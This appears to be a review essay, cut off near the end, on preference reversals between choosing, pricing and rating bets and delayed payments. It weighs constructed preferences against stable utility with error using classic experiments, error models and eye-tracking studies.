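# Preference reversals between choosing, rating and pricing: constructed preferences or error around true values

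## What a preference reversal is and the two ways to read it

A preference reversal occurs when a person ranks one of two options higher when asked one way, but ranks the other higher when asked another way. Psychologists first demonstrated the effect around 1970 with simple monetary bets, which are still usually used to study it. Economists took it up because they infer what people want from both what they choose and what they will pay, and the two should agree. The effect also matters to people who train AI systems on human judgements, since some of those judgements are choices and others are ratings.

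Suppose one bet has a 19% chance of paying $23.50, another has a 94% chance of paying $4.75, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both have the same expected value (prize times probability), about $4.47. A woman who may play one of them chooses the 94% bet. An hour later, she names the lowest price at which she would sell each bet if she owned it, and she asks $6 for the 19% bet and $4.40 for the 94% bet. She has priced the bet she chose $1.60 below the one she turned down.

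Researchers call a bet with a likely, modest win the P-bet and one with an unlikely, large win the $-bet. The response mode is how a person has to answer, whether by choosing, stating a price or giving a rating.

*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) sets out why the woman's choice and prices conflict. If she named her true minimum prices, she is indifferent between the $-bet and $6. She prefers $6 to $4.40, and she is indifferent between $4.40 and the P-bet. If her preferences are transitive, meaning that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C, she must prefer the $-bet to the P-bet. But she chose the P-bet. Either her preferences are not transitive, or choosing and pricing do not express the same preferences. The second possibility would violate procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. Braga considers this requirement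 essential to any theory of rational choice, so its failure would be more serious than a failure of transitivity. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) concluded that intransitivity could not adequately explain the effect, and that its primary cause was a failure of procedure invariance, above all the overpricing of $-bets.

### The standard experiment

Participants see pairs of bets, each containing a P-bet and a $-bet with nearly the same expected value, and say which they would rather play. Later they see the bets one at a time and put a price on each, usually the lowest price at which they would sell. The experimenter then checks whether the bet they chose from each pair is also the one they priced higher. Leaving ties aside, there are four possible results for each pair, because participants can choose either bet and price either one higher.

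| | Higher price on the P-bet | Higher price on the $-bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses the P-bet** | Both favour the P-bet | Standard reversal |
| **Chooses the $-bet** | Non-standard reversal | Both favour the $-bet |

The design comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In earlier work, they had noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while their prices depended mostly on the amounts of money. This meant they could build pairs of bets that would produce the standard reversal, in which people choose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

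The 173 students in their first experiment only imagined playing the bets. A typical pair set a 99% chance of winning $4 (with a 1% chance of losing $1) against a 33% chance of winning $16 (with a 67% chance of losing $2). The students chose the P-bet about half the time, yet they put the higher price on it in under 12% of cases, and 127 of them reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the P-bet. Indifference does not explain this, because the students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, on a scale from 1 to 4, and those who chose the P-bet averaged 3.10 when their prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 when they did not. The reversals may stem from how the students priced the $-bets. On average, they priced P-bets 7 cents below expected value and $-bets $3.56 above it, although no bet in the experiment had an expected value over $4.45.

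In the second experiment, 66 students stated the most they would pay to buy each bet. The overpricing of $-bets disappeared (the average price fell to 4 cents below expected value), and standard reversals became less common but still occurred. This pattern fits utility theory poorly. The theory allows some reversals between choices and buying prices, because a person who buys a bet faces the prizes minus the price. It allows none between choices and selling prices, yet reversals were more common with selling prices.

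Lichtenstein and Slovic also used their 49 pairs of bets to examine which features of the bets were related to choices and which to prices. The larger the $-bet's prize relative to the P-bet's, the more people priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of .55), but the ratio of prizes was almost unrelated to choices (−.03). Differences in the possible loss correlated with choices (.82) but had no comparable effect on prices.

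In the third experiment, fourteen students were tested one at a time. They made each choice and stated each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played for real money on a roulette wheel. They sold their bets through the BDM mechanism, in which a random offer decides the sale and stating one's true price is the best policy. Standard reversals still made up 32% of all answers. Afterwards the experimenter tried to talk eleven of the students out of their reversals. Six gave way after a little persuasion. Three more changed an answer only after he described a "money pump", in which he would sell the student the $-bet at the student's own high price, swap it for the P-bet the student liked better, buy the P-bet back at the student's own low price, and start again. The other two would not change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about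 the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

### The economists' attempt to remove it

Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that people who only imagine a bet have no reason to think hard about it. They also had doubts about the psychologists' one experiment with real stakes, in which the prizes were in points and the students learned the exchange rate only at the end. Those students also played every bet, so their winnings, and perhaps their appetite for risk, changed as they went along.

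Grether and Plott reused the earlier pairs of bets with two groups. One group received a flat $7. The other played for money, and each person was paid according to one of their decisions, drawn at random at the end. When people chose the P-bet, they priced the other bet higher 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the group playing for money. A second experiment tested whether the word "sell" led people to ask too much out of bargaining habit. Participants instead named the amount of money they would find exactly as good as the bet, and reversals were about as common as before. Grether and Plott came to accept that the phenomenon was real.

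The table shows the percentage of all answers in each cell for the three 1971 experiments and the two 1979 groups.

| | Both favour P-bet | Both favour $-bet | Standard reversal | Non-standard reversal | Standard minus non-standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, selling prices, imagined play | 8.5 | 45.9 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| 1971, buying prices, imagined play | 26.1 | 34.1 | 27.1 | 12.7 | 14.4 |
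| 1971, selling prices, real play | 25.0 | 38.1 | 32.1 | 4.8 | 27.3 |
| 1979, flat fee | 20.0 | 45.3 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.3 |
| 1979, real play | 9.9 | 55.3 | 26.4 | 8.4 | 18.0 |

Overpricing a bet costs the seller money only if the random offer falls between the bet's true value and the stated price. Braga reports that the economist Glenn Harrison, who replicated the 1979 design, put the expected cost of inconsistency at 0.6 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if that decision turned out to be the one that counted. Braga replies that this is a minimum, because Harrison could observe only prices and choices. The true value of an overpriced $-bet may lie well below the price of the P-bet, which would make the mistake more expensive. It seems fair to say that the 1979 study ruled out indifference to imaginary money as the whole explanation, but did not show what people would do if a reversal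 cost them a day's pay.

### Why the asymmetry matters more than the total

People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012) had 24 participants choose twice between the same two bets, for 50 pairs, knowing that one decision would be paid out for real. Participants picked the same bet both times in only about 79% of cases. With this much inconsistency between identical choices, choices and prices will sometimes disagree too, whatever people's preferences are like. A high total of reversals is therefore weak evidence against procedure invariance. An imbalance between the two kinds of reversal is harder to attribute to carelessness, since we would expect errors to produce both kinds. In this experiment, as in the older ones, the standard reversal was the systematic pattern.

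*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the asymmetry between the two kinds of reversal equals the share of answers that choose the P-bet minus the share that price it higher. Cases where both answers favour the P-bet count towards both shares, so they cancel. In the first experiment of 1971, the shares were 51.0% and 11.6%, and the gap of 39.4 points appears in the last column of the table. The asymmetry therefore measures how far a group's ranking moves when the response mode changes, while the total number of reversals combines that movement with scatter.

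The best-known claim from 1979 is that real money made reversals more frequent. Standard reversals rose from 56% to 70% of P-bet choices, but people playing for money chose the P-bet less often (36% of the time, against 49%). As a share of all answers, standard reversals fell slightly and non-standard ones rose, so the asymmetry between them shrank from 23.3 points to 18.0. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, therefore doubts that the effect grew at all. The effect did persist with real money, contrary to economists' hopes.

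Asymmetry is not proof of a systematic cause, however. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote down a model of pure error to check. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the P-bet, *r* the probability of choosing the wrong bet by mistake, and *s* the probability of putting the two prices in the wrong order by mistake. A standard reversal then has the probability

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

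and a non-standard one has the same formula with p and 1 − p exchanged. Subtract, and the asymmetry comes to (2p − 1)(s − r). It is zero if people divide evenly between the bets or if both response modes are equally error-prone, but not otherwise. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the model after testing it only at p = ½, where it must predict equal numbers of both reversals. Braga let all three quantities vary and found that the model came much closer. For the first experiment the best fit has 12% of people truly preferring the P-bet, a 46% error rate in choosing and none in pricing, which works out at roughly 40% standard and 6% non-standard reversals. The data still reject it, and choices that are almost coin tosses sit badly with the strong preferences the students reported. But errors with no built-in direction can evidently produce a very lopsided table when one response mode is much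 noisier than the other.

### Ratings

A rating can contradict a choice just as a price can. Lichtenstein and Slovic noted that, under utility theory, attractiveness ratings and prices must both agree with choices, because the same underlying values are supposed to determine all three. In their earlier work with bets, ratings had followed the probabilities much as choices did, so prices were the obvious place to look for a conflict. Ratings and choices may not agree in other settings, though. Someone who chooses one option and then rates the other higher has reversed in the same sense, and the same two explanations are available.

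### The two readings in symbols

Write A(x, m) for the value that governs a person's answer about option x in response mode m. In choosing, the person takes the option with the larger A; in pricing or rating, the option with the larger A receives the higher number. Under the hypothesis of stable preferences,

A(x, m) = u(x) + b(x, m) + e(x, m).

The latent utility u(x) is the single underlying value that every response mode is supposed to measure, so it does not depend on m. The other two terms make up the error. The noise e(x, m) is random variation that averages to zero, and the response-mode bias b(x, m) is a systematic distortion specific to one way of asking.

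Under the hypothesis of constructed preferences, which Slovic later developed into a general thesis,

A(x, m) = v(x, m) + e(x, m),

and no common u stands behind the different v's. The value that a person arrives at while choosing and the value that the same person arrives at while pricing may rank the bets in opposite orders, and neither is a distorted report of something more basic. The answers can still be noisy.

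O'Donoghue and colleagues put the same contrast in terms of money. For a bet and a sure amount, each person has one indifference value for choices and one for stated valuations, and preferences are stable if the two are equal. Their tests allow more noise in one response mode than in the other but assume that the noise is symmetric and therefore unbiased.

"Error" can mean either noise or bias, and the two are easily confused. Suppose the woman with the two bets really values the P-bet at $4.30 and the $-bet at $3.80. If her price for the $-bet is merely noisy, it might be $6 today and $2 next week, but the average of many such prices would settle near $3.80. If her pricing is biased, her prices might cluster around $6 however often she answers, and averaging them would not recover her true value. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) presents a model in which random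 error produces biased prices. In the model, people find some options hard to compare with sums of money. Their choices are noisy but unbiased, while their valuations shrink toward the middle of the range of prices on offer, so they overvalue bets with a small chance of winning and undervalue bets with a large one.

Any pattern of constructed preferences can also be described as stable preferences with biased prices. Let u be the values inferred from choices, and let b be the difference between those values and the ones inferred from prices. If b can be anything, no experiment can count against a latent utility. The hypothesis is testable only if its defenders limit the bias, for instance by predicting from the task alone which option people will overprice and by how much. Calling b a bias also assumes that choices are closer to the truth than prices are. One could just as well start from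 the prices and call the choices distorted.

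## The case that preferences are built while people answer

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) is the best-known statement of the view that people form preferences in the course of answering. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can only be maximising a utility if equivalent descriptions of the options, and equivalent ways of asking about them, yield the same preference order.
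2. In many experiments they yield different orders.
3. The differences are regular, and they follow from the mental steps that each way of asking encourages.
4. When options are important, complex or unfamiliar, people have no complete ranking in their heads from which to read off an answer.
5. Therefore, in such cases, people construct their preferences as they answer.

The evidence extends beyond bets. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic thinks people who are choosing look for a reason they could defend, such as saving more lives, while people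 filling in a figure have to work out how much money a life is worth. He also thinks people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward for the odds, usually by too little.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because no experiment observed the absence of a ranking. Slovic infers that absence from the second and third premises, but those would also be true of someone who had a complete ranking and reported it badly. He distinguishes three views of values. On the first, which is the hypothesis of stable preferences, values are like body temperature, which people perceive and report as best they can, possibly with bias. On the second, people know their values as they know the multiplication table. On the third, which Slovic favours, there is often no value until someone asks.

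Slovic's conclusion has practical consequences for surveys that ask what people would pay for clean air or wetlands. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended that survey designers act as architects who help people build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists, because people may have no existing value to uncover. Simon (2008) uses the same image to describe the wider literature on decision making.

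### How much people construct

"Preferences are constructed" can mean several things, and some of them are much harder to defend than others.

The most radical claim is that people have no values for the options before they are asked about them. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized". Krantz argued that people have many goals with no common measure, so a complete ranking of options may be impossible even in principle.

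A more moderate claim is that people have basic values but build the trade-offs between them. Everyone who considers a bet wants a larger prize and a better chance of winning. What people may lack is a fixed rate at which they would give up one for the other. Let g₁(x) be how good option x is on its chance of winning and g₂(x) how good it is on its prize. Then the value that governs an answer in response mode m is

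v(x, m) = w₁(m)g₁(x) + w₂(m)g₂(x),

where the g's stay fixed and the weights w depend on the response mode. Suppose the P-bet scores 9 for its chance and 2 for its prize, and the $-bet scores 2 and 9. With weights of 0.6 on the chance and 0.4 on the prize, the P-bet wins by 6.2 to 4.8. If pricing swaps the weights, the $-bet wins by the same margin. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic developed models of this general kind.

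The weakest version of the claim is that people have a settled value for each option but assemble their answers from whatever comes to mind. Someone asked for a price may think first of the large prize and not consider some of the other things that matter to her. In this version people construct the answer more than the preference, so it is hard to distinguish from a latent utility with a response-mode bias.

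### Assigning each reversal to a cause

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a sure amount of money to each pair of bets in their 1990 experiments to distinguish intransitive preferences from failures of procedure invariance. Participants priced both bets, chose between them, and chose between each bet and the sure amount. The researchers diagnosed only the standard reversals in which the sure amount fell between the participant's two prices.

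The woman who chose the P-bet over the $-bet asked $4.40 for the P-bet and $6 for the $-bet. If the sure amount is $5 and her other choices agree with her prices, she takes the $-bet over $5 and $5 over the P-bet. Since she also chose the P-bet over the $-bet, her choices form a cycle. If she takes $5 over the $-bet, she has overpriced the $-bet relative to her choices. If she takes the P-bet over $5, she has underpriced the P-bet.

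For bets, 10% of the reversals were intransitive and nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the $-bet alone. In the remaining quarter or so, people underpriced the P-bet, with or without overpricing the $-bet. One proposed cause of the overpricing is scale compatibility, the tendency to give money more weight when the answer is also in money.

A second experiment used delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Participants chose the sooner payment 74% of the time but put a higher immediate cash value on the later one 75% of the time. Reversals appeared even though there were no probabilities to misunderstand. The table shows how the method classified these reversals, treating the later payment as the $-bet.

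| Later payment or sure cash? | Sooner payment or sure cash? | Diagnosis | Share of 104 reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later payment | Cash | Intransitive choices | 15% |
| Cash | Cash | Later payment overpriced | 55% |
| Later payment | Sooner payment | Sooner payment underpriced | 12% |
| Cash | Sooner payment | Both | 18% |

These results became the standard explanation for reversals. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, argue that the method could not have detected some of the likely causes. Of the 296 reversals with delayed payments, the method excluded the 192 in which the cash amount did not fall between the two prices. It also could not identify cases in which someone had overpriced the sooner payment.

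Li and Loomes illustrate this with an imaginary person who usually chooses the sooner payment over the later one. When he chooses between each payment and cash, he values the later payment at £925 and the sooner one at £875, but he prices them at £1,250 and £1,150. If the experimenter offers a cash amount between his prices, say £1,200, he will choose it over either payment. The method then records that he overpriced only the later payment, although he overpriced both. By offering £900 instead, the experimenter would have discovered that his choices are also circular, since he would choose the later payment over £900, £900 over the sooner payment, and usually the sooner payment over the later one.

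To avoid these problems, Li and Loomes asked every question four times. Participants chose between £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years, stated an immediate cash value for each, and chose between each payment and eleven cash amounts from £400 to £1,400. The choices against cash gave a second valuation for each payment, the point at which a participant was as likely to take the cash as to wait. All the payments were hypothetical. Averages for the 102 participants in the main analysis were:

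| | Value from choices against cash | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| £1,600 in 1.5 years | £879 | £1,245 |
| £2,500 in 5 years | £892 | £1,500 |

For both payments, people stated higher values than their choices implied, and the gap was larger for the later payment. When stated values were compared with direct choices, 47 people showed the standard reversal and one showed the opposite pattern, which is close to the 1990 result. Li and Loomes used each person's median value and majority choice, so random variation in single answers is unlikely to explain the reversals.

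The more surprising result comes from choices alone. Thirty-eight people chose the sooner payment over the later one most of the time, although their choices against cash implied that they valued the later one more. Only two people did the opposite. When Li and Loomes ignored differences of £25 or less, the count was still 29 to 1. A single latent utility with symmetric noise should not produce this pattern, because the payment with the higher utility should do better both against cash and head to head. People who build their trade-offs afresh for each comparison could easily produce it. The experiment covers only one pair of payments, but its result is harder to reconcile with stable preferences than overpricing is, because errors in stating prices cannot explain it.

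### What people look at and what comes to mind

If people build their answers differently in each response mode, they should also gather information differently. Slovic describes an experiment in which Schkade and Johnson used a computer program to record how long people looked at probabilities and at payoffs. When people reversed their preferences, they had spent a larger share of their time on payoffs while pricing than while choosing, but the shares differed little when they did not reverse. In a second experiment, people's ratings of how attractive the bets were often contradicted their prices. People seemed to start from the payoffs when pricing and from the probabilities when rating, and then adjust. Schkade and Johnson later manipulated the starting point, which made these reversals significantly less common.

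People choose between two bets but price one at a time, so choosing and pricing differ in more than the use of money. Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, therefore compared pricing with ranking while tracking the eyes of 59 students. Thirty students stated a minimum selling price for each of 120 bets. The other 29 saw the same bets six at a time and ranked them by how much they wanted to play them. Both groups then chose one bet from each of 60 pairs.

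| | Pricing group | Ranking group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the $-bet | 29.2% | 33.2% |
| Priced or ranked the $-bet higher | 68.8% | 24.9% |
| Looks at prizes per look at probabilities, while choosing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Looks at prizes per look at probabilities, while pricing or ranking | 1.42 | 0.73 |

Pricing moved people toward the $-bet by almost 40 percentage points, and ranking moved them away from it by about 8. Their gaze shifted in the same directions. Participants who ranked had more on the screen at once, which could affect where they looked, but the gaze result held when the researchers counted only consecutive looks at the same number.

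Asking for a price clearly changes where people look, but looking was only weakly linked to how students priced individual bets. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used a separate set of choices to estimate each student's certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that the student would find as good as the bets. Selling prices exceeded these estimates by €4.41 on average for $-bets and €1.18 for P-bets. Each extra look at a $-bet's prize was associated with about 3 cents more overpricing, which adds up to only roughly 30 cents per bet. The balance of looks between prizes and probabilities also didn't predict which pairs a student would reverse on, which is disappointing after Schkade and Johnson's results.

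Query theory traces preferences to what people retrieve from memory. According to the theory, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as why they should take an option and then why they should not, and the earlier questions bring up more reasons than the later ones. The wording of a problem affects which question comes first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers. Wording had a modest effect on the order of people's thoughts (0.34 standard deviations). Where experimenters manipulated that order, the effect of wording on choice fell from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39.

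This is good evidence that the order of thoughts causes part of the effect, because the experimenters manipulated that order. But more than a third of the effect remained. These are also framing effects, in which the description of the options changes, so they bear on preference reversals only by analogy. The result fits the weakest version of the construction thesis as well as the stronger ones, because a person could hold a definite value and still retrieve a lopsided set of reasons.

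### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people have definite money values for ordinary goods. They showed 55 MBA students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

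Another of their experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price for people to remember. People who first considered hearing it for 50 cents later asked for about 60 cents on average, and people who first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises. Ariely and his colleagues concluded that people's first valuation is largely arbitrary, but that they keep later ones consistent with it. People's prices can therefore look like the product of stable preferences even though a random number set their level.

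Replications have found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found at most weak effects on prices for everyday goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Random numbers probably do influence prices in some settings, but the threefold gap for the keyboard is a poor guide to the size of the effect. If nearly everyone prefers the keyboard to the trackball whatever their starting number, they presumably had that preference before the experiment, which limits how far the arbitrary prices can show that preferences are constructed.

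### From different processes to different values

None of this evidence settles whether a latent utility exists. Slovic himself compares choosing to putting two objects on a pan balance, and pricing to weighing each one on a sliding scale. For physical weight, both methods give the same answer about which object is heavier. If they didn't, people would suspect a faulty scale before they concluded that objects have no weight. Similarly, someone could look at different things while choosing and while pricing, but still be judging the same underlying values, more accurately in one task than in the other.

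Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think that a focus on money drives the overpricing of $-bets, and they describe this overpricing as a departure from people's "true certainty equivalents". Researchers can therefore accept all the evidence about attention and still assume that people have a latent utility.

People trust measurements of weight, though, because many different instruments give similar readings. Methods of measuring preferences give consistent results only some of the time. In the eye-tracking experiment, rankings came fairly close to choices, which suggests that pricing is the inaccurate method. But in Li and Loomes's experiment, people's choices between each option and cash conflicted with their direct choices between the options, so it isn't obvious which method is inaccurate.

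Calling this "overpricing" also treats choices as the standard, although Slovic says the label does not make the choice the true preference. One could equally describe the same people as choosing the cash too readily.

That description is quite plausible for delayed payments. Li and Loomes calculate that their participants' choices imply interest rates of 23% a year for the later payment and 49% for the sooner one, while their stated values imply 11% and 18%. The lower rates are closer to those found in most of economic life. People may undervalue delayed payments when they choose, and their stated values may be more accurate.

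Construction theorists can reply that they do not need to decide which answer is distorted, whereas anyone who calls an answer biased must eventually say what the unbiased answer would be. This is a fair objection to defenders of latent utility who simply assume that choices are correct. But an unbiased answer may still exist, even though nobody has identified it yet.

The most radical version of the thesis looks wrong for bets. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues included four pairs in which one bet was better than the other in every respect, and none of their 59 participants chose the worse one. People evidently know before anyone asks that they want more money and better odds, but they may not know how much of one they would give up for more of the other.

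### Simonson's case for inherent preferences

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who had discovered some of the effects that construction theorists cite, argued in 2008 that the field had taken the idea of construction too far. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) set out his case in *The Synthesis of Preference* and largely agree with it. Simonson defines inherent preferences as "stable preference components or dispositions" that exist in a person before anything has tested them. His example was a pillow that he liked immediately, as if it had revealed a preference he did not know he had.

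Simonson argued that experimenters design their options to produce surprising effects. Lichtenstein and Slovic, for example, designed bets that would make choices and prices conflict. Such experiments show that people can construct preferences as they answer, but they provide little evidence of how often this determines what people do. Simonson also complained that researchers mostly study the moment of decision. Preferences may be steadier once people have used what they chose, and few experiments check whether an effect lasts.

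Kivetz and colleagues add that many demonstrations that preferences are constructed depend on preferences people already have. In the decoy effect, for example, an option becomes more popular when the experimenter introduces another that is similar but clearly worse. The decoy can work only on people who already see that it is worse.

They suggest that people have stable dispositions toward general qualities such as comfort, speed or sweetness, and use them to construct preferences for particular products. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already like sweet things, and will prefer chocolate to broccoli the first time they try both. This is close to the view that people have basic values and construct the trade-offs between them.

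Construction theorists replied that they had never denied any of this. *The Construction of Preference* restricts its claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a direct response to Simonson, argues that stable preferences are compatible with construction, because a person who weighs the same considerations in the same way each time will keep reaching the same answer. The paper also points out that context can affect how much people enjoy an option once they have it, so their enjoyment doesn't reliably show what they wanted beforehand, and it objects that the idea of an inherent preference is unclear.

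Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently difficult to test whether an inherent or a constructed preference lay behind a particular choice. Simonson's pillow might have appealed to him because of something in the shop that he never noticed. One of the models they discuss, from Tversky and Simonson, shows why the dispute is so hard to resolve. It gives the value of option x in context S as

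V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S),

where v is the value that x has in any context, g is the contribution of the context, and θ is the weight of that contribution. If the response mode is part of the context, θg takes the place of the response-mode bias. Kivetz and colleagues treat it as a constructed part of the preference, while someone who believes in a latent utility would treat it as error and predict the same answers.

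## Random error around a stable utility

The simplest defence of a latent utility is that each person has one ranking of the two bets but sometimes makes mistakes when choosing and sometimes when pricing. This model involves no response-mode bias. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected it in 1971, but later researchers revived it after finding that it fitted some experiments well, and others have extended it.

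### Two error rates

*The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) uses Lichtenstein and Slovic's model, with q as the share of people who truly prefer the P-bet. As before, r is the rate of mistaken choices, s is the rate of misordered prices, and the model treats the two kinds of mistake as independent.

A standard reversal occurs when someone who prefers the P-bet chooses it but misorders her prices, or when someone who prefers the $-bet chooses the P-bet by mistake but orders her prices correctly. Among people who prefer the P-bet, standard reversals therefore exceed non-standard ones by (1 − r)s − r(1 − s) = s − r. Among people who prefer the $-bet, non-standard reversals exceed standard ones by the same amount. Weighting the two groups by q and 1 − q gives the asymmetry of (2q − 1)(s − r).

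Suppose that 70% of people prefer the P-bet, that they choose wrongly 10% of the time, and that they misorder their prices 40% of the time. Standard reversals make up 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 27% of answers, and non-standard reversals make up 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 15%. The gap of 12 points matches the formula, which gives 0.4 × 0.3. Error rates are the same whichever bet a person prefers, but standard reversals are still nearly twice as common because most people prefer the P-bet, so most pricing mistakes put a higher price on the $-bet.

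The same answers give different reversal rates when reversals are counted as a share of the people who made each choice. In this example, 66% of people choose the P-bet and 41% of them reverse, while 34% choose the $-bet and 44% of them reverse. Many researchers report reversals this way, which can hide an asymmetry or even flip its direction.

If r and s are both below one half, the model cannot produce a group in which most people choose the P-bet and most price the $-bet higher. The share of people who choose the P-bet is ½ + (2q − 1)(½ − r), and the share who price it higher is ½ + (2q − 1)(½ − s). Both shares fall on the same side of one half as q, so errors can move a group toward an even split but not past it. In the example, 54% of people still price the P-bet higher.

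The error rate r has a natural ceiling of one half. Braga reasons that someone who misunderstands a choice or stops concentrating will pick at random, and so be right half the time. The ceiling is less secure for pricing. Braga imagines a person who, when her mind wanders, names any amount between zero and the prize with equal probability. Given a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32, she then prices the $-bet higher 87.5% of the time, because its prize is four times as large. Her error rate is therefore 87.5% if she prefers the P-bet and 12.5% if she prefers the $-bet. Such errors could lead most people to price the $-bet higher even if most prefer the P-bet, but because they systematically favour one option, they are closer to a response-mode bias than to noise.

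### Whether money makes the model fit

Berg and colleagues call the model "noisy maximization". They fitted it to experiments in which people only imagined the bets, watched them being played but won nothing, or played for real money. Across earlier replications, the total reversal rate was 41% with imaginary bets and 36% with paid ones, a much smaller change than the change in how well the model fit.

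| | Chose P-bet | Priced P-bet higher | q | r | s | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, earlier replications | 52.4% | 31.8% | 0.318 | 0.409 | 0.000 | Rejected |
| Imagined, new experiment | 67.2% | 39.6% | 0.396 | 0.410 | 0.000 | Rejected |
| Played without pay, new experiment | 60.3% | 49.6% | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.390 | Not rejected |
| Paid, earlier replications | 41.1% | 28.4% | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.091 | Exact |
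| Paid, induced risk aversion | 92.7% | 88.0% | 0.991 | 0.065 | 0.113 | Exact |
| Paid, induced risk seeking | 14.6% | 32.4% | 0.005 | 0.142 | 0.322 | Exact |

An exact fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the model has three adjustable quantities and the four possible results, which must add up to 100%, provide only three independent numbers. The model is rejected in the rows where most people chose the P-bet but most priced the $-bet higher, and at least one of those majorities was clear. With payment, the model could fit the earlier replications, largely because fewer people chose the P-bet. The gap between choosing and pricing also shrank, but only from about 21 points to 13. Payment does not always make the results fit the model. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real play, 57% of choices favoured the P-bet but only 30% of price orderings did, although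 that experiment had just fourteen participants.

The estimated error rates are also hard to believe. By these estimates, people made mistakes only in choosing when they imagined the bets, and only in pricing when they watched the bets being played. For the paid replications, the model requires an error rate of about a third in choosing. At that rate, people offered the same choice twice would pick the same bet only 0.669² + 0.331² = 56% of the time. Kim, Seligman and Kable's participants did so 79% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 12%. Their bets were different, so the comparison is rough, but the estimate still looks too high.

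The last two rows are better evidence because the experimenters knew which bet each person ought to prefer. Berg and colleagues paid people in points, which determined their chance of winning a prize in a second lottery. They set the exchange rate so that one group did best by avoiding risk and the other by seeking it. When people in the risk-averse group chose the $-bet by mistake, they priced the P-bet higher 80% of the time, which is roughly what we would expect if errors were independent. In the risk-seeking group, non-standard reversals were 18 percentage points more common than standard ones. The formula predicts this too, since q was close to zero and pricing was noisier than choosing.

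Even here, errors did not average out. People in the risk-averse group priced bets about 4 points too high on average without payment and about 2 points too high with the largest payments. The experiment also shows how well people report a preference they were given, but not whether they have a settled preference of their own.

Repeated answers show more directly where the noise lies. In *Are Preference Reversals Errors?* (2004), Schmidt and Hey extended the error model and tested it on people who faced the same kind of problems on five occasions, making choices on three and giving selling and buying prices on the other two. They attributed a considerable fraction of reversals to pricing errors and very few to choice errors, the opposite of the estimates from paid replications. They also concluded that scale compatibility could not be the main explanation by itself. Repetition is better at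 exposing a price that varies between occasions than one that is always too high.

### Noise that depends on the bets

The two-error model uses the same error rates for every pair of bets. In a model that the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy published in 2009, the chance of a mistake depends on what the bets offer. Each person has a fixed expected utility u, and only the answers are random. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, describe how it works. For any two bets A and B, the model first finds what they have in common, which is the best bet that is no better than either of them. For a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50, the common part is a 19% chance of $4.75. Let a be the utility that A adds to the common part, and b the utility that B adds. The person chooses A with probability

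φ(a) / [φ(a) + φ(b)],

where φ is a function that never decreases and is zero at zero. If A is better than B in every respect, the common part is B itself, so B adds nothing and no one chooses it.

The model applies the same rule to pricing, which it treats as a comparison between the bet and every possible sum of money. The stated price is a random draw from a distribution in which the chance of a price below a given sum equals the chance that the person would choose that sum over the bet.

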